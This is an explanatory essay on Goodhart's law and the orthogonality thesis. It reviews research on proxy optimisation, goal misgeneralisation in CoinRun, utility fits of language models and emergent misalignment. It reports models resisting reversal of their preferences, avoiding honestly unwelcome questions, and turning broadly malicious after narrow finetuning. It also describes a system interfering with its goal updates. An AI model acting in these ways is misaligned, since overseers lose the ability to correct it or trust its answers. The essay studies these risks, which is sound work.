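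Alexander himself doubts that the ellipse fits his moral examples. The person with the strongest grip still has strong arms, but a believer would see a universe of drugged nervous tissue as an abomination rather than the second-best outcome. Something other than the ellipse has to explain losses that large.

### When rare values dominate

A few options may have enormous value for one of the agents. Suppose every project saves between 0 and 10 lives, with each number equally likely. One project in a thousand also makes paperclips, always many thousands of them, though the number varies widely. The welfare agent cares only about lives, while a second agent cares about both and values each paperclip as much as a life.

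| Projects to choose from | Average lives saved if the welfare agent chooses | Average lives saved if the second agent chooses |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.1 | 9.1 |
| 100 | 9.9 | 9.4 |
| 1,000 | 10.0 | 6.8 |
| 10,000 | 10.0 | 5.0 |

With ten projects, probably none makes paperclips, so the two agents choose the same one. With 10,000, several almost certainly do, and the second agent chooses the one that makes the most. That project saves five lives on average, the same as a project picked at random.

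Statisticians call a distribution heavy-tailed if the probability of a value above x falls more slowly than any exponential function of x. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* studies an agent that maximises U = V + X, where V is what we care about and X is everything else that affects the agent's score. Suppose X is independent of V. If X is heavy-tailed and its tail is sufficiently heavier than V's, the expected value of V falls back to its overall average for options with higher and higher U. If X has a tail lighter than an exponential and V has no upper limit, the expected value of V grows without limit as U increases.

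The two cases differ because a very high total is most likely to arise in a different way in each. On a bell curve, each further step up is much rarer than the one before, so V and X are most likely both fairly high. With heavy tails, one of them is more likely to be extremely high while the other is ordinary.

The post's title refers to Goodhart's law, usually stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak version, in which optimising the measure too much is useless for the real goal, from a strong version, in which it harms that goal. They prove that which version applies depends on the tail of the distribution of the discrepancy between the goal and the measure. A rise followed by a fall, as in the last column of the table, seems to be common. *Goodhart's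 Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) finds this pattern with high probability across a wide range of environments and pairs of reward functions.

It is much less clear how often real discrepancies are heavy-tailed. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) examined two models that engineers use to score language models' answers, and the scores looked mostly light-tailed. They warn that future scoring models may differ, since heavy tails are common in the world at large.

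One reader of *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* objected that V and X are hardly ever independent. Smiling faces are ordinarily a sign of happy people, but they wouldn't be in a world with far more lifeless copies of people than people. The objection is serious because independence limits the damage. According to the post, if X is independent of V, selecting for a high total never leaves V below its average. Optimisation can do worse than chance only if a high X goes with a low V. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) constructs a case like this, in which further optimisation drives the real goal to zero.

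### Features that a goal leaves out

Competition for resources is an obvious reason why a high X might go with a low V. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, model a person who cares about several features of the world and a machine whose goal includes only some of them. In their example, a company runs a system that recommends content. It cares about advertising revenue (A), the quality of users' engagement (B), the diversity of the content (C) and the well-being of the community (D), and its utility is A + B + C + D. Attention and screen space are limited, so

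$$A^2 + B^2 + C^2 + D^2 \le 100$$

Well-being is extremely hard to measure and diversity is costly to measure, so the designers tell the system to maximise A + B.

Let us add some starting values, and assume that no feature can fall below zero:

| | A and B, each | C and D, each | Company's utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 7 | 16 |
| Partway | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| End | 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 |

At first the system makes the company better off by improving the neglected features. Then it takes too much from the other two features and leaves the company worse off than if it had never run the system.

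Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if such a system settles into a stable state, it always leaves the omitted features at their lowest possible level. This happens even if the system has nothing against diversity, because if any omitted feature were higher, the system could lower that one a little, use the freed resources to raise A or B, and get a better score.

They also show that the loss can be as large as we like under two conditions. The first is roughly that pushing the world too far in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. This holds, for instance, if each feature matters less and less as there is more of it. The second is that at least one omitted feature can fall low enough. If people start to harm each other, a community's well-being can fall far below zero, and then the end of the table would be much worse.

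The size of the loss depends on what an agent can do as well as on what it wants. A paperclip maximiser with a single project's budget and one that could take apart the Earth would ignore the same things we value, but the second could destroy far more of them.

*How hard to achieve is eutopia?* suggests that the features that make the long-term future valuable may also multiply instead of adding up. If there were ten features and a civilisation got 80 per cent of the way on each, it would achieve only 0.8^10, or 11 per cent, of the possible value. If it scored zero on any one of them, it would achieve nothing. But a narrow target can still be likely to be hit if someone aims at it. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) points out that very few ways of shaping metal produce an aeroplane, yet there are many aeroplanes because engineers set out to build them. An agent whose goal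 included all ten features would aim at all ten, but an agent whose goal left one out might score zero on it and achieve none of the possible value.

### Dividing a budget

Two agents can also care about exactly the same things and weight them differently. Suppose an agent spends a share x of its budget on nets and the rest on missions, and puts a weight w on nets and 1 − w on missions. If its utility is linear in spending, it maximises

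$$w x + (1-w)(1-x)$$

and it should spend everything on whichever has the larger weight. An agent with a weight of 0.51 on nets buys only nets, while one with a weight of 0.49 funds only missions. Moving the weight by 0.02 has moved the whole budget.

The result is very different if spending has diminishing returns. With square roots, the agent maximises

$$w\sqrt{x} + (1-w)\sqrt{1-x}$$

At the best split, the last pound does as much good on either side, so w/√x = (1 − w)/√(1 − x). Solving this for x gives

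$$x = \frac{w^2}{w^2 + (1-w)^2}$$

Now moving the weight from 0.49 to 0.51 raises the share spent on nets from 48 to 52 per cent.

How an agent spends the money is a poor guide to how much it would lose if another agent controlled the budget. If the linear agent that prefers nets loses control to the one that prefers missions, every pound goes to missions instead of nets, but the first agent's utility falls by only 4 per cent, from 0.51 to 0.49. The table gives this loss for other pairs of weights, as a percentage of the utility each agent would have had if it controlled the budget.

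| Weights on nets | Spending on nets, linear | Loss, linear | Spending on nets, square root | Loss, square root |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51 and 0.49 | 100% and 0% | 4% | 52% and 48% | 0.1% |
| 0.7 and 0.3 | 100% and 0% | 57% | 84% and 16% | 28% |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 100% and 0% | 89% | 99% and 1% | 78% |
| 1 and 0 | 100% and 0% | 100% | 100% and 0% | 100% |

Diminishing returns nearly eliminate the disagreement between agents with similar weights, but they don't reduce it between agents that put no weight on what the others value. The paperclip maximiser puts no weight on either nets or missions.

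A larger budget doesn't change any of these percentages, but it puts more lives at stake. *How hard to achieve is eutopia?* notes that if value is linear in resources, the long-run future can't be close to the best possible unless almost all resources go to the favoured use. Goals with an upper limit are easier to accommodate, and more resources mean less conflict for agents that have them. An agent that wants only to protect ten villages would fight over a budget that covers ten, but if there were enough money for a thousand, it could take its share and leave the rest to others.

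### Are people paperclippers to one another?

Yudkowsky has argued that human value is fragile. A powerful agent that shared all our values except our dislike of boredom, for example, might fill the future with one excellent experience, repeated for ever. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith reconstructs the reasoning in his essay series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*. Two slightly different utility functions may be correlated over the outcomes people normally deal with, but an agent that optimises hard enough searches a vastly larger space, where the correlation breaks down. The best outcome according to one function then scores about as well on the other as a random outcome would.

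The same reasoning applies to humans. Some of Carlsmith's friends would be happy with endlessly repeated bliss, or with life in a simulation, so by Yudkowsky's standards they seem to be paperclippers. Classical utilitarians want to maximise happiness minus suffering, while negative utilitarians want only to minimise suffering. The two groups are often similar people who think in similar ways, but with unlimited power one would aim for a universe full of bliss and the other for an empty one. Even two classical utilitarians with slightly different definitions of pleasure might each find the other's ideal universe worthless. Taken to its conclusion, this reasoning implies that none of us could trust anyone else with the future, or even ourselves tomorrow, because a book or a love affair might change our values.

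Carlsmith thinks a great many people would still produce something much better than paperclips, and that the argument needs a fuller account of when and why the correlation breaks down. It does need one, because when the two agents' values followed bell curves with a fixed correlation, the second agent lost only a tenth, however many options the first agent searched.

He also thinks the question is misleading, because people have never needed identical values to live together. They are partly protected by the fact that none of them can rearrange the universe alone. One reader of the essay added that if sharing the world with more people whose values differ from ours were always bad for us, population growth would be too. Yet few people would prefer an Earth with 800 million inhabitants to one with 8 billion just to have a larger share of the power. The comparison is reassuring only if the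 newcomers are willing to live by common rules, and the same reader acknowledges that it could go badly if AI systems were warlike or banded together against humans.

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, worries about people with little power who try to maximise. In *EA is about maximization, and maximization is perilous*, he says that maximising X means setting everything else aside for X, which is "a terrible idea unless you're really sure you have the right X". Effective altruists disagree about what the good is. Some think the future is better the more people it contains, and others think nearly the opposite. If both groups maximised without reservation, each would have to treat the other as an opponent. It is also unclear whether utilitarianism always requires honesty, and Karnofsky thinks trust would suffer badly if even a fifth of the movement decided it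 didn't. He believes effective altruists mostly avoid these problems because they are moderate people with mixed values, and that their theory has little to do with it.

Karnofsky argues that a goal can be a bad one to spread even by its own standard, since many of the people who adopt it will pursue it badly. He is answering the possible objection that a competent maximiser would avoid dishonesty and feuding if they do so much harm. Another commenter thought Karnofsky had misjudged the danger, because people already want to be liked, to seem normal and to have an ordinary family life. In the commenter's view, these desires mostly push people towards moderation, and they may be more likely to forget why maximising matters.

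### What moderation costs

One way to limit the damage is to forbid an agent to change whatever its goal leaves out. In the recommendation example, the company could require the system to keep diversity and well-being at 7 each. Those two features already use 98 of the 100 units of resources, so the system would have to leave everything as it was. The company's utility would stay at 16 instead of falling to 14.1, but it couldn't rise to 20 either. The company would also have to know which features to protect.

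The company would do better to let the system run and change its goal in time. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that a person who keeps updating the goal can get steady improvement, which in this case could take the company to 20. This works only if the system doesn't waste resources, change the world faster than the person can react, or interfere with the updates. If it might waste resources without limit, the only safe course is to switch it off immediately.

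Carlsmith favours a different kind of limit, one that protects what belongs to other agents. He imagines a group of kind, law-abiding people who spend their spare money on paperclips. Most of us would no more stop them than we would stop people collecting stamps. Carlsmith thinks we should show similar restraint towards AI systems that have other values and respect other people's boundaries, but not towards murderers or torturers. A utilitarian might not show this restraint, because with enough power they might have the same reason as Bostrom's pleasure-maximising machine to replace human bodies.

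Suppose the paperclip lovers come to own most of the universe through fair dealing and go on obeying the law. Nobody dies, and everyone else has more space than they could want, but most of the galaxies become paperclips. Carlsmith would consider this a catastrophic waste, but he thinks it is a very different kind of loss from being killed and wouldn't justify the same kinds of resistance.

An agent could also satisfice, which means accepting any option that is good enough. Whether this helps depends on the threshold. Suppose the second agent, which values paperclips as much as lives, has 10,000 projects to choose from. If it picks at random from all the projects that score at least 9, it will save about 9.5 lives on average instead of 5. But if it refuses anything below 11, only the projects that make paperclips qualify, and the average falls back to 5. Kwa and colleagues note that their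 results about ever-higher thresholds could describe a satisficer, so one with a high enough threshold has the same problem as a maximiser.

When two goals are closely correlated, both agents do worse if the first agent satisfices than if it picks its best option. If it picks at random from the top tenth of its options, its average score is 1.75 and the second agent's is 1.58. If it picks the best of 1,000 options, the averages are 3.24 and 2.92.

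Another possibility is to give one agent several goals. A commenter on Alexander's essay suggested taking a set of utility functions that roughly agree in ordinary cases, and choosing the option whose lowest expected utility across the set is highest. Suppose a church hospital would save 6 lives and bring 6 people closer to God. The nets score 10 and 1 on these two goals, and the mission scores 1 and 10, so this rule chooses the hospital. The hospital saves four fewer lives than the nets would, and brings four fewer people closer to God than the mission would.

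Somebody still has to decide which goals belong in the set. If we add the paperclip maximiser's goal, the hospital, the nets and the mission all score 0 on it, while the factory scores 0 on the other two goals. Every option's lowest score is then 0, so the rule gives no way to choose between them. Another commenter asked which utility functions you would give a paperclip maximiser.

Trade lets agents keep their own goals. Suppose the welfare agent wants only grain, the paperclip maximiser wants only steel, and each owns 50 tonnes of each. If they swap, each ends up with 100 tonnes of what it wants instead of 50. They only have to agree on the exchange, though they need some way to make sure the other side delivers. If both want only steel, one for hospitals and the other for paperclips, they have nothing to swap, because one can gain steel only if the other loses it.

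Trade also gives nothing to an agent with nothing to offer. If the paperclip maximiser owned all the grain and steel, it would have no reason to part with any. Carlsmith reports that Yudkowsky expects people to have nothing to offer advanced AI systems, which might bargain with each other and leave humanity out. Dividing power among many such systems wouldn't necessarily help, because one that wants staples and another that wants thumb tacks could make a peaceful treaty that leaves no room for people. Carlsmith largely agrees, and he concludes that those who care about other things will need enough power of their own to protect those things.

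## Do existing AI systems keep goals and skill apart?

The formula for expected utility has a separate term for the goal, so an engineer can put any goal there. A trained neural network has no separate part for the goal unless its designers build one in. Some researchers have done this for agents that move around simulated rooms or control simulated bodies. Language models learn from text and then from feedback, and it is much harder to tell what goals they have, or whether they have any.

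### Goals as a list of weights

An animal that stops being thirsty and becomes hungry still knows where the river is, but it values water less and food more. *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (Barreto, Dabney and colleagues, 2016) presents agents that can similarly reuse what they know when their reward changes.

They describe each step by a list of features φ, such as how much food and water the agent gets. The reward is a weighted sum of the features, and the weights w express the goal:

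$$r(s,a,s') = \phi(s,a,s') \cdot w$$

The agent learns how much of each feature to expect in total if it takes action a in state s and follows policy π afterwards, with later steps discounted. These totals are called successor features and written ψ. The value of the action is then

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) = \psi^{\pi}(s,a) \cdot w$$

The successor features depend on how the world works and how the agent acts in it. Only the reward weights, w, represent the agent's goal.

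Suppose an agent starts in a workshop and chooses at every step whether to spend the next step there or in a clinic. A step in the workshop makes 4 paperclips, a step in the clinic treats 1 patient, and the discount factor is 0.5. Always choosing the workshop gives a discounted total of 4 + 2 + 1 + … = 8 paperclips and no patients, while always choosing the clinic gives no paperclips and 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 2 patients.

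| Goal | Weights on paperclips and patients | Always workshop (8, 0) | Always clinic (0, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paperclips only | 1, 0 | 8 | 0 |
| Patients only | 0, 1 | 0 | 2 |
| A patient is worth 3 paperclips | 1, 3 | 8 | 6 |
| A patient is worth 5 paperclips | 1, 5 | 8 | 10 |

To switch goals, the agent multiplies the same totals by different weights. It doesn't have to learn anything new about the two rooms.

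Successor features describe a particular policy, but a new goal may call for a policy the agent has never followed. Suppose the agent also counts its trips between the rooms, and its new goal is to make as many trips as possible. The always-clinic policy makes one trip and the always-workshop policy makes none. Going back and forth forever would be worth 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 2.

Barreto and colleagues deal with this by having the agent score each action under every policy it has stored and take the action with the highest score. From the workshop, going to the clinic and then following the always-workshop policy makes two trips, worth 1.5. Staying in the workshop is worth at most 0.5. So the agent goes to the clinic, then returns to the workshop by the same calculation, and keeps going back and forth, which neither stored policy does.

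They proved that an agent using this method does at least as well on the new goal as any of its stored policies would, provided its estimates are exact. The further the new weights are from any it has trained on, the further it can fall short of the best possible policy. An agent trained to make paperclips and drawing pins should therefore do fairly well at making staples, but the guarantee is much weaker if its next goal is to treat patients.

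In one experiment, an agent crossed four rooms, collecting some objects and avoiding others. The rewards for three classes of object changed every 20,000 steps, giving 250 tasks. The agent with successor features earned more than twice as much reward as one that reused its old policies in a simpler way. In another experiment, a simulated arm practised reaching four targets and also got better at reaching eight others. However, its designers had already given it the terms needed to express the new goals, because its features were the distances to all twelve targets. Changing the weights on features that measure only food and water can't give an agent the goal of making paperclips.

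*Advantages and Limitations of using Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2017) reports that reusing successor features made agents learn new tasks much faster, but that features meant for many tasks shouldn't depend on the best policy for one of them.

### A body that accepts any reward

Touati, Rapin and Ollivier (2022), in *Does Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Exist?*, set a more ambitious target. After exploring an environment without any rewards, a zero-shot agent should be able to pursue any reward function in that environment without more learning or planning. The method that did best in their tests, forward-backward representations, learns its own features instead of relying on features chosen by a designer.

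It learns two functions. B converts each state into a list of numbers, and F summarises the future that follows an action. To give the agent a goal, an engineer takes a sample of n states, scores each one with the reward function r, and calculates

$$z = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} r(s_i)\,B(s_i)$$

The result, z, encodes the goal. The agent then takes the action with the highest value of F(s, a, z) · z. Because it was trained on many codes, it already has a policy for each and doesn't have to build one from a few old policies.

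When they learned from good recorded experience, these agents reached 85 per cent of the performance of agents trained directly on the rewards. *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that the method can in theory represent any reward function, but calls its training only "pseudo reward-free", because the agent has to practise with codes that stand for rewards. Even these agents therefore develop their skill by pursuing goals, though they don't have to end up with any particular one.

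Tirinzoni, Touati and colleagues at Meta (2025) applied the method to a much harder problem in *Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models*. Their model, Meta Motivo, controls a simulated human body with 23 moving parts. It learned partly by practising with goal codes and partly by imitating about 29 hours of recorded human movement. The researchers then gave it 45 reward functions for behaviour such as jumping or moving forward.

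Meta Motivo scored 61 per cent as much as agents that trained from scratch on each reward. Across all the tests, which also included reaching set poses and copying movements, it achieved 73.4 per cent of the best specialists' performance. A larger version scored 72 per cent on the rewards. A planner that worked out its movements during each test beat the original model by about 18 per cent on the rewards, but needed at least half an hour for an episode that took Meta Motivo 12 seconds.

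The scores may understate how well Meta Motivo did. Fifty people watched clips of it and of the specialists, and found that both carried out the rewarded tasks about equally often. They judged Meta Motivo's movement more natural in 83 per cent of cases and the specialists' in 4 per cent. This is because its training also gave it credit for resembling the recordings, whatever its current goal was. Imitation acts rather like a second goal that the user can't switch off. This helps when the reward is for something people often do, but the model does poorly on movements on the ground, which are very different from those in the recordings.

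Without the recordings, the method tends to fall back on a few policies that work badly for most goals if its experience doesn't cover enough of the environment. The agent can still be given any reward, but it will be much better at pursuing some than others. *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also lists the need for good exploration as a drawback of the approach.

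Some goals can't be written as a sum of rewards for individual steps. *Soft Forward-Backward Representations for Zero-shot Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities* (2026) gives an example of such a goal. The best policy for it is to choose uniformly at random, and a forward-backward agent may never find that policy.

Meta Motivo also senses only its own body, so it can't find its way around a building or pick up a piece of wire. *OMG* (2026) describes it and a similar system, BFM-Zero, as working close to the level of basic movements. Both systems separate goals from skill quite well, but their goals are postures and motions.

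### The coin at the end of the level

More often, designers train a system on one reward and hope that it learns to pursue what they intended. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) showed in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that it may learn to pursue something else. In the video game CoinRun, an agent starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin, which is the only source of reward. During training, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent still dodged the enemies and obstacles, but it usually ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

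In goal misgeneralisation, an agent in new surroundings remains competent but pursues a different goal from the one its training rewarded. An agent that had lost its skill would instead get stuck at the first obstacle. To make the distinction precise, researchers compared how well a series of moves fits an agent pursuing some goal with how well it fits a policy with no goal. In a simple maze, an agent that kept returning to where the goal used to be had a 99.99 per cent probability of being goal-directed. The probability was 7 per cent for an agent that had memorised a single route and moved at random when it started somewhere else.

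The reward in CoinRun couldn't have corrected the error, because getting the coin and reaching the end of the level required the same actions throughout training. The researchers expect agents to settle on whichever goal is easier to learn or brings reward more often along the way. If so, training is more likely to produce some of the goals that fit the reward than others.

It is less clear what goal the agent had learned. It might have been aiming for the right-hand side or for the wall, so Langosco and colleagues let it pass through the wall. It carried on to the right in all 114 cases where it got that far. But this type of agent has two parts, an actor that chooses actions and a critic that estimates how much reward is still to come. The critic's estimates were highest just before the wall, and they hardly changed when a coin was visible. The two parts had learned different substitutes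 for the coin, so an engineer could not have looked up the agent's goal in any one place.

In another game, the agent learned to pursue an instrumental goal much as if it were a terminal one. It earned rewards for opening chests and needed a key for each. Keys were scarce during training, so collecting them was a good way to earn rewards. When the researchers made keys plentiful, the agent went out of its way to collect all of them before opening the last chests, although half were useless.

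We could still describe the CoinRun agent as wanting the coin but being mistaken about where to find it, since we can't tell goals from errors by behaviour alone. Either way, it could use its skills to reach something other than the coin. But the two goals called for almost the same skills, so the experiment doesn't show that an agent trained to collect coins could use what it had learned for a completely different purpose.

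Later experiments have mostly looked for ways to prevent the failure. Langosco and colleagues had already found that placing the coin at random in 2 per cent of the training levels helped a great deal. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level would later go for coins anywhere. *CoinRun* (2023) describes an agent that learned to seek the coin by continuing to train on the new levels, without any information about their rewards. These remedies work well when designers know which two things they accidentally kept together in training, but in a more complicated task the designers may not know.

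### Do language models rank outcomes consistently?

Nobody writes a utility function for a language model, but its choices might still fit one. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues tested this with 23 models and a list of 500 outcomes, which included receiving a kayak, a 10 per cent fall in global poverty and a devastating asteroid impact. They showed each model two outcomes at a time and asked which it would prefer. They asked repeatedly and in both orders, because a model doesn't always give the same answer.

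They then tried to find numbers that would reproduce the answers. Each outcome gets an average utility μ and a variance σ². To predict how often the model will choose x over y, they divide the gap between the averages by the combined spread:

$$k = \frac{\mu_x-\mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2}}$$

The predicted probability is the chance that a draw from a standard bell curve falls below k. If x averages 1, y averages 0, and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose x about 84 per cent of the time.

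Numbers can't represent a model's preferences well if those preferences often go round in circles, for example if it prefers a kayak to a horse, a horse to a flat in New York, and the flat to the kayak. A model that chose by coin toss would produce a circle in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes, while the largest models did so in less than 1 per cent. Larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at the average value of its possible results, weighted by their probability, as an agent that maximises expected utility would.

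The researchers also looked for instrumental goals. Suppose the probability of promotion is 0.7 with hard work and 0.2 with idleness, and that promotion is worth 10 and everything else is worth nothing. An agent that valued work only as a means to promotion would value hard work at 7 and idleness at 2. The larger models' answers fitted patterns like this fairly well, but not when the researchers assumed unrealistic probabilities, such as hard work making promotion less likely. We would expect this if the models had worked out where hard work leads, but also if they had only learned from text how highly people value it.

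Some of the preferences were disturbing. For instance, OpenAI's GPT-4o seemed willing to give up about ten American lives to save one Japanese life, although it might deny this if asked directly.

Larger models had more similar preferences, which Mazeika and colleagues suspect is because they learned from much the same text. So in the language models that people have built, skill and goals don't vary independently. Someone who knew only that a language model was very capable could make a reasonable guess about its preferences. This doesn't refute Bostrom's thesis, which is about which agents are possible.

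They also tried changing a model's preferences directly, by training a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, to match the choices of a simulated assembly of American citizens while penalising changes in how it processed ordinary text. Its agreement with the assembly's majority rose from 73.2 to 90.6 per cent. On open questions, it picked its own highest-ranked option 30 per cent of the time, compared with 36.6 per cent before. The training changed what the model preferred much more than how often it acted on its preferences, though it hadn't done so very often to begin with.

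### Problems with asking

*From Stability to Inconsistency* (2025) notes that rewording a multiple-choice question can change a model's answer, and recommends asking about the same situation in many ways. Mazeika and colleagues checked this for GPT-4o and a smaller version of it. Each model ranked outcomes in much the same order across seven languages, across several wordings of the question, and in the middle of long programming tasks.

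A model may also choose whichever option comes first, regardless of what it is. Averaging over both orders turns such answers into a 50–50 split, which looks like indifference. Mazeika and colleagues argue that it is indifference, which a model expresses by always answering "A" when it isn't allowed to say so directly. As evidence, they show that the averaged answers fit a utility function much better. A critic could reply that averaging would improve the fit whatever caused the habit, because it removes a major source of inconsistency.

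A model can also rank outcomes consistently without having to act on its ranking, so *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) made 20 models carry out the tasks they chose. Many of these models were more capable than the ones in *Utility Engineering*, and again the more capable models chose more consistently. Several models strongly favoured options listed in a particular position, and the researchers corrected for this too.

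The models were more likely to choose the shorter version of a task when the task was tedious, such as sorting words alphabetically, than when it was creative, such as inventing metaphors. They also avoided questions where an honest answer would be unwelcome. A model would choose such a question over an otherwise similar one only about one time in seven (a gap of 310 points on the Elo scale used for chess ratings).

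These preferences may be real, but they concern what the model does, not the results. A paperclip maximiser would sort words all day if that led to more paperclips. The models also agreed less about jobs than about questions, and they tended to agree with models of similar strength.

Even when models act on their choices, a researcher has to separate preferences from mistakes. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) estimates both together. It assumes that a model tends to choose the options it prefers, with some noise, and occasionally picks at random. Without some such assumption, the same choices would also fit a model that had the opposite preferences and always chose wrongly.

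### Would a model work harder for what it prefers?

If a model really wants one outcome more than another, the chance of bringing it about should affect how it works. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, looked for this effect in seven models. They first repeated the preference tests from *Utility Engineering*, and the results supported that paper's findings. Their fitted utilities predicted 94.4 per cent of the choices they hadn't used for fitting.

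They then asked each model to write essays, summaries of grant proposals, reports on technical failures and translations from Chinese. They presented each task as a competition and told the model that if its entry won, a sponsor would pay for a particular outcome, such as saving a number of lives in some country. Each model wrote one entry for an outcome it had ranked high and another for one it had ranked low. Other models judged which entry was better without knowing what was at stake.

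The researchers also varied the prompts in other ways to check that the models could do better or worse work and that the judges would detect the difference.

| First version compared with second version | How often judges preferred the first |
|---|---|
| High-ranked outcome or low-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
| Urged to make an effort or not urged | 76.8% |
| Told it is "world-class" or only "skilled" | 61.2% |
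| Harmful cause or no cause mentioned | 40.5% |

The 51.2 per cent is indistinguishable from chance, and the preferred outcome did not reliably improve any model's work on any task. Urging the models to try hard worked well, so there was clearly room for improvement. Their work also got worse when winning would support something harmful, which shows that they did not ignore what the prompt said about the consequences.

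Zhou and Ackerman conclude that consistent preferences in a test of choices shouldn't count as evidence that those preferences motivate a model elsewhere. They do accept that some kinds of training and use can lead models into goal-directed or misaligned behaviour, citing among other evidence 2025 experiments by Betley and colleagues and by Lynch and colleagues.

The tested models were mostly not the most powerful available, and how well someone writes is only one sign of what they want. A professional translator might care deeply about famine and still translate no better for a famine charity. *Value Leakage* (2026) measured persistence. It gave models a task that would lead to a donation, and how long they kept trying depended on who would receive the money. The study stopped 106 of 850 runs by Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro after 300 turns because the model was still going. A preference may therefore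 affect whether a model gives up even if it doesn't affect how well the model writes.

In the expected utility formula, U ranks outcomes and also determines every choice the agent makes, but in these models the ranking seems to influence only some kinds of behaviour. If so, a utility function can describe a model's answers very accurately without determining how the model does its work.

### Narrow training with broad effects

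If a model kept its goals separate from its skills, engineers could change how it handles one subject without affecting the rest. But training a finished model a little further on a narrow set of examples, such as bad advice about car repairs, can make it behave badly on unrelated questions. Researchers call this effect emergent misalignment.

The effect is broad, but the model misbehaves much more on some questions than on others. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried to find out why. They varied the schedule of the extra training to look for a model that learned the narrow task equally well but behaved better elsewhere, and found no strong examples. They could use the model's internal activity before the extra training to partly predict which questions would bring out bad behaviour. They also found that the training shifted this activity in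 similar directions for the narrow examples and the unrelated questions.

What a model learns about one task also affects how it behaves in general. This supports Heylighen's view that language models absorb values along with knowledge. But a small amount of further training can disturb those values, so his confidence that a model wouldn't suggest anything monstrous to make more paperclips seems much less justified.

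Emergent misalignment counts against the idea that an engineer can change one part of a trained model's behaviour as neatly as Barreto and colleagues can replace a list of weights. It need not count against the orthogonality thesis, because a model that became malicious and stayed just as clever would have changed its goals without changing its intelligence. The unevenness also makes it doubtful that the model has simply exchanged one terminal goal for another.

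### A goal in the prompt

The easiest way to give a language model a goal is to write it in the prompt. Mazeika and colleagues did something similar when they asked Llama 3.3 70B to answer as various American politicians. Its rankings for Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had a correlation of 0.98, while those for Sanders and Donald Trump had a correlation of 0.13. Changing the name was enough to produce a very different ranking, even though the model's knowledge and abilities stayed the same.

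This is good evidence that one system can rank the same outcomes in different ways, but it is no evidence that the model has Bernie Sanders's terminal goals. A model that makes excellent plans for a paperclip factory because the prompt tells it to may care no more about paperclips than Yudkowsky's imagined people who make them for pay.

One way to look for a terminal goal would be to withdraw the instruction to pursue it. A paperclip maximiser would try to carry on, because stopping would mean fewer paperclips, while a model that was only following instructions would stop. But a refusal to stop would be hard to interpret if the prompt had described a character who never gives up.

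*Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) argues that a model has no single set of values for a test to find. It treats the values a model expresses as a product of what training has fixed, the situation and the way the model reasons, so they vary within a range. A prompt changes the situation and can move the model within that range. Researchers have to try many prompts to learn how wide the range is, and they can infer little from a single dramatic answer about what the model would do in other circumstances.

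A prompt doesn't completely override the tendencies a model acquired in training. Zhou and Ackerman's models did worse work for harmful causes, even though the prompt asked them to win. The results of an experiment that assigns a goal therefore reflect both that goal and the model's own tendencies. If a model told to make paperclips declines to do something terrible to make more of them, it may be planning poorly, or its training may have given it a tendency that outweighs the instruction.

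A model given a goal in words also has to apply it consistently. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, studied systems that ask a language model how much a particular person would pay for things. If the person would pay £30 for a lamp and £20 for a clock, they should be willing to pay £10 to exchange the clock for the lamp. The models' answers were often inconsistent with each other, and no single utility function could summarise them accurately. An agent that relied on those answers might prefer the lamp or the clock depending on how it asked the question.

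Whether models would try to keep a goal is a separate matter. Mazeika and colleagues asked about futures in which the models' preferences had reversed. Larger models were more opposed to reversals of their strongest preferences, as Bostrom would expect of an agent that protects its goals. But the models were again answering questions about imagined outcomes, and the researchers say the answers don't show that the models would actively resist a change.
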